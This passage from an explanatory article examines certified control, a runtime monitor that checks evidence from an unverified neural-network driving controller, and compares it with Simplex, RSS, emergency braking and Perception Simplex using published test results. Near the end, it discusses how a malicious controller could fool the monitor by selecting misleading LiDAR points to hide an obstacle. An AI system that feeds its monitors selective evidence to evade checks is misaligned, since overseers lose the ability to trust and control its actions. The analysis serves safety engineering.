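Guajardo and colleagues tested the monitor on four scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car followed another car, approached a stationary car, met a bicycle crossing the road, and drove behind two vehicles so close together that the controller might mistake them for one. The researchers based the bicycle scenario on the 2018 Uber crash, in which the victim was pushing a bicycle across the road. In the simulation, the monitor found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking.

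This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Guajardo and colleagues attribute the real crash partly to the Uber software's failure to identify the pedestrian reliably. In their simulation, however, the controller correctly separated the bicycle from the rest of the scene, and only the distance check failed. The scenario therefore tested whether the monitor would catch a bad decision based on good perception, which a conventional monitor could also do. They report no error rates for any scenario.

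The design may also be hard to carry over to a real car. It needs a signed three-dimensional velocity for every LiDAR point, but most LiDAR sensors don't measure velocity. The rest measure only the part along the laser beam, so they would miss most of the velocity of a bicycle crossing the road. The grid check also needs a point for every patch of open sky, which the certificate represents as a reading at infinite distance. A real sensor would get no echo from the sky, but it might also get none from a very dark or mirror-like object.

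Guajardo and colleagues also report that the monitor cannot detect when the controller has split one object into several, and that it does not account for sensor noise. They add that it can reject a correct certificate when the laser strikes a surface at a shallow angle, because neighbouring points then lie far apart.

### Railway signs

Outside MIT, *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) used the architecture to check signs in railway shunting yards. It measured how often the monitor was right, which the MIT group's papers did not do for the car.

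The researchers chose three German signs that look alike, each with a pair of matching shapes set at a different angle. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. The neural network YOLOv8 finds a sign in the camera image and classifies it. The monitor then looks for two separate shapes of similar area and angle, and checks that their angle is within 18 degrees of the angle expected for that sign.

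Few labelled railway images were available, so Roßbach and Leuschel generated their own. They took a small number of sign images, blurred, resized, brightened or otherwise altered them, and pasted them onto pictures taken from trains. This gave 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs. They tested three sizes of the network:

| Network | False detections without monitor | False detections with monitor | Correct detections without monitor | Correct detections with monitor |
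|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The monitor removed all but 5 of the 14,086 false detections. It also removed 10–15% of the correct ones, so the share of signs the system found fell from 52–61% to 47–52%. Each check took about 0.7 ms, compared with 2–8 ms for the network.

Roßbach and Leuschel call the loss of correct detections minor, but its importance depends on the sign. Rejecting a genuine Sh1 makes the train wait longer than necessary, while rejecting a genuine Sh0 could let the train run past a stop signal, unless the rejection itself makes the train stop. The published results combine all three signs, so they don't show how often the monitor rejected a genuine stop sign. Roßbach and Leuschel leave unrecognised signs to other safety measures in their project.

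The near-perfect removal of false detections might not carry over to real yards either, because all the test signs came from a few originals. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the monitor's code, and they call for field tests before anyone uses it on a train.

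## How does it compare with Simplex and other runtime assurance, and what are the objections?

Certified control is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of monitoring an unverified controller and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, opens with an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

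The F-16's system overrode a human, but engineers can put the same kind of system around a neural network. The safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so they don't have to redo it when that controller changes. Certified control has the same advantage, which matters for cars because their software changes often.

### Simplex

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the reasoning behind Simplex in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 thesis, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem.

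*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's own, explains why the backup should be simple. It models the chance that a program runs for time t without failing as e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose one program has a 90% chance of completing a mission without failing. If the developers split the same effort between three separate versions and use a majority vote, each version has a 73% chance and the three voting together have only an 82% chance. If they instead spend half the effort on a backup that is a tenth as complex, the backup has a 98% chance. The model is crude, but it shows why one simple backup can be more reliable than several complex ones.

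The slides also give the example of a student who has to write a sorting program. He is sure he can write a slow method correctly, but has only a 50% chance of getting a fast one right. His best plan is to run the fast method, check whether the result is sorted, and use the slow method if it isn't. This works because checking whether a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, and certified control relies on the same difference in difficulty.

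In a moving vehicle, the switch has to happen before the failure does any harm. As Jackson and colleagues describe Simplex, the designer defines a safe region of states, which excludes collisions and other unsafe outcomes. A smaller recovery region inside it contains the states from which the high-assurance controller can always keep the system safe. The system switches controllers at the boundary of this smaller region.

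Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between the safe region and the recovery region with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. If the backup controller brakes at a constant rate a, a car with speed v and a gap d to the wall is in the recovery region when d ≥ v²/2a. For a speed of 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², the boundary is 40 m from the wall. A real system would have to switch to the backup slightly earlier to allow for delays. On the Boeing 777, the controller based on the 747's control laws serves as the high-assurance controller.

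### What each design has to trust

Hobbs and colleagues define a runtime assurance mechanism as a function of two inputs, the system's state and the main controller's proposed action. An aircraft's instruments measure much of its state directly, but a car's state includes the position of every nearby pedestrian and vehicle, which perception software has to infer. Certified control replaces the state input with a certificate.

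Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes each road user responsible for certain safety manoeuvres, so that nobody crashes if everybody carries theirs out. According to Jackson and colleagues, the car checks these rules in the last phase of planning, and the checker is not isolated from the rest of the software. Automatic emergency braking is separate and simple, but it covers far fewer situations.

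| Design | What must work correctly | What interprets the sensors | What triggers intervention | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Backup controller, switching logic, sensors, perception, actuators | The car's perception software | The car reaches the edge of the recovery region | The backup controller takes over |
| RSS | Perception, planning, sensors, actuators | The car's perception software | A planned action breaks a rule | The car makes the manoeuvre the rules require |
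| Automatic emergency braking | Radar, braking logic, brakes | Simple radar processing | The car in front is dangerously close | The car brakes, possibly too late |
| Certified control | Monitor, sensors, low-level controller, actuators | The main controller, whose evidence the monitor checks | A certificate fails or does not arrive | The monitor normally brakes |

Certified control is weaker than Simplex in the last column. The designer of a Simplex system has to show that the backup controller can recover from every state in the recovery region. Jackson and colleagues proved that their monitor checks certificates correctly, but not that braking after a rejection keeps the car safe. The stopping distance test serves much the same purpose as a recovery region when the obstacle is stationary and straight ahead, but a further argument is needed to show that braking is safe in a bend or on a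 slippery road. Jackson and colleagues also say that the low-level controller, which certified control still relies on, would benefit from verification.

The approaches can be combined. For example, a certificate could include RSS rules for traffic crossing at an intersection, which the MIT prototypes did not cover. Jackson and colleagues' contribution is to organise the checks so that less of the software has to be trusted. They do not claim that the checks themselves are especially new.

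The Certified Control paper also discusses "reasonableness monitors", which compare perception output with rules about the world and can reject, for example, a mailbox that appears to be crossing the street. These monitors catch absurd mistakes, but they can miss a failure to detect a pedestrian, because the scene may look reasonable without one.

### A safety layer with its own LiDAR

Two 2022 papers by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, a group that includes Sha, bear directly on the "choose two" argument. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* analyses an existing LiDAR algorithm called Depth Clustering, which uses no machine learning. *Perception Simplex* puts the algorithm in a safety layer that runs alongside the main controller. Jackson and colleagues had considered and rejected this kind of simple, separate perception.

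Bansal and colleagues first reduced what the safety layer has to perceive. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied, but not what occupies them. They surveyed fatal crashes and found several in which the software failed to register an obstacle at all. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

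The LiDAR sensor has a vertical stack of lasers, so it produces a column of points in each direction. The algorithm treats the lowest point as part of the road, then calculates the slope from each point to the one above it. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it as an obstacle.

A simple proof shows that this works when at least two laser beams hit an upright obstacle on a flat road. The slope is 0° along the road, some angle α between the last road point and the first point on the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α, so at least one change is 45° or more. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only when α is above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues used this to calculate the height of the lowest obstacle the algorithm will always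 detect at a given distance. They extended the analysis to sloping obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small errors in the measured distances.

The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range returns a reading.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means nearly 18 cm at 75 m for the sensor they studied.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For that sensor, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, so the car would need extra sensors mounted lower down.

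The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Labelled obstacles posed a collision risk in 7,565 cases, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into pieces, which left no missed obstacles.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers evaluated their own method, and the cases were not independent. The ten split detections, for example, were all of the same vehicle in consecutive frames. The test also measured only missed obstacles, so it doesn't show how often the algorithm would raise a false alarm.

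In Perception Simplex, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those that the main controller reports. It brakes if it finds one on a collision course that the main controller has missed. Bansal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of at least a chosen height that the main controller has missed, as long as the car stays below a speed limit. The limit is the highest speed v for which

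v²/2a + vL ≤ D,

where a is the braking rate, L is the computing delay and D is the distance at which the safety layer reliably detects the obstacle, minus a safety margin.

For a simulated car braking at 7.5 m/s² and obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, they calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 miles per hour. This implies that D is only about 21 m, although the sensor had a range of 100 m. They also assumed a computing delay of 10 ms, but measured worst cases of 38 ms for detection and 10 ms for the response. Using the combined 48 ms lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

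They ran 2,400 simulations of one scenario, a stationary vehicle in the car's path, at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they hid the vehicle from the main controller. Below the speed limit, the results were the same as for a car that braked from the start. Even that car could not always avoid a collision, because it needed 15 m to stop from 15 m/s and some runs began with a gap of 10 m. Above the limit, there were more collisions with the safety layer than with braking from the start.

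So "choose two" looks too pessimistic for LiDAR in clear weather. The safety layer is simple enough to analyse and sensitive to large stationary obstacles, but its tolerance is less certain because the proof does not cover the parts of the algorithm that reduce false alarms. In one simulated run without faults, the safety layer caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed.

Bad weather is harder to handle. According to the researchers, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The car can slow down to allow for the shorter range, but it would still get false readings from particles in the air. Snow therefore remains a problem, since any reliable filter for these readings would have to become part of the proof.

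Part of the safety layer's tolerance also comes from trusting the main controller's decisions. It does not intervene if the main controller reports a plastic bag and drives over it, or if it reports a deer and drives into it. Bansal and colleagues accept this because hitting the deer might be safer than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer cannot determine which is safer. Planning therefore stays in the trusted base. A certified control monitor would reject the action in both cases, so it would catch a bad decision to hit the deer but would also brake for the bag.

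The designs also respond differently to missing data. Perception Simplex brakes when it detects an obstacle, while certified control brakes unless it has evidence that the road is clear. If a very dark car absorbs the laser light, Perception Simplex may get no points from it and drive on. In certified control, the missing points would leave a gap in the certificate, and the monitor would brake. But beams that run almost level along an open road may also return nothing, and a strict monitor would brake then too.

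This kind of safety layer may suit aircraft better than cars. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies it to air taxis, again with a LiDAR algorithm that uses no machine learning. When the taxi is too high for the LiDAR to reach the landing site, any reading must come from an obstacle.

### Objections and replies

Jackson and colleagues raised the main objections to certified control themselves, some in 2019 and others in 2021.

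**Braking can be dangerous**, for example when a truck is close behind. In 2019, Jackson and colleagues suggested giving the monitor direct access to sensors just to check whether braking is safe. But the monitor would then have to interpret what is behind the car, which is the sort of work the architecture was meant to keep out of it. Requiring the main controller to also certify, in every cycle, that the car could brake safely would fit the design better. The monitor would still have no good option when neither driving on nor braking had a valid certificate. Simplex has a similar problem in dense traffic, where there may be no backup controller that is safe in every situation.

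**A bug in the main controller can stop a car that is safe.** If the main controller drives well but fails to produce a good certificate, the monitor brakes anyway. A Simplex system would not intervene, because it switches controllers only when the car's state becomes dangerous.

Jackson and colleagues reply that stopping is reasonable when the software has failed, and that critical systems routinely do this. They concede that stopping is more problematic when it is itself risky. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after a software error, and say the flight might not have succeeded even if the system had ignored the error. The example hardly helps their case, since the shutdown led to the loss of the rocket.

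In their later tests, the lane monitor rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden by other cars. This contradicts their stronger claim from 2019 that a failed check generally means the car is "driving blind".

Wrongful rejections would have to be extremely rare. If the monitor checks 20 certificates a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, the car will brake for no reason about once every 14 hours of driving.

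**Genuine readings can mislead**, as with the trailer of pipes in the 2019 paper. Jackson and colleagues admitted that certified control makes this worse in one respect, because a malicious controller could look for misleading readings and put only those in the certificate. They thought the attack would have limited effect.

It might be more effective than they suggest. The gap limit Richmond used allows neighbouring points to be 90 cm apart at 96 m, so two or three well-placed beams in each row could hide a trailer 2.5 m wide if the load had openings in the right places. Tighter limits would make this harder, but they would also let the controller delete fewer snowflakes, because the monitor cannot tell a deleted snowflake from a deleted pipe.

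In 2021, Jackson and colleagues proposed a variant in which the monitor has its own sensor feed and the certificate only lists where to look. Those readings would not need signatures, because they would no longer pass through the main controller. The variant would not solve the pipe problem, because the controller would still choose where the monitor looks.

**The certificate covers only the hazards its designers thought of.** As examples of what it could miss, the 2019 paper lists boulders rolling down a mountainside, an unusually slippery road and a road that has collapsed in an earthquake. A collapsed road could even pass the minimum distance test, because the laser beam travels further when it shines into a hole.

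Jackson and colleagues accept that any model of the world is incomplete. In 2021 they argued that the LiDAR certificate's limits make its guarantee narrower but no less credible. This is true of what the monitor checks, but passengers care about whether the car crashes. Other kinds of runtime assurance have the same weakness. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

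**Each check uses data from a single moment and gives a yes or no answer.** Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation that later versions could remove. The monitor could use several frames, as with hidden lane lines, and accept a gap in one scan if the same gap did not keep appearing.

Waiting for more scans would reduce false alarms but slow the response to real obstacles. If the monitor waited for three more scans, 50 ms apart, a car at 20 m/s would travel another 3 m. Keeping track of earlier scans would also complicate the proof. Measurement noise is easier to handle. If the sensor's error is never more than 2 cm, the monitor can add 2 cm to the required distance and still give a definite answer.

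**End-to-end driving software may be unable to produce a certificate.** Certified control assumes the main controller can justify its actions. An end-to-end system uses a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, so it may never produce a list of obstacles or a pair of lane lines to put in a certificate. Jackson and colleagues call this approach exciting but dangerous, because the network may behave unpredictably in situations its training data did not cover.

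That is a reason to want a monitor, but the network still needs a way to satisfy one. A fairly simple answer for obstacles is to have a separate program take the network's proposed path and collect LiDAR points showing that the path is clear. Nobody would have to trust this program, because the monitor would check its certificates as usual.

Lane lines would be harder. A separate lane finder might disagree with the network about where the lane is, and the monitor would then brake even if the network was right. A car with only cameras would have a more basic problem. In 2019, Jackson and colleagues doubted that any selection of pixels could convincingly support a claim about the scene, and said camera-based perception would need other mechanisms to supply evidence. They later designed a camera certificate for lane lines, but they still used LiDAR to show that the road was clear.
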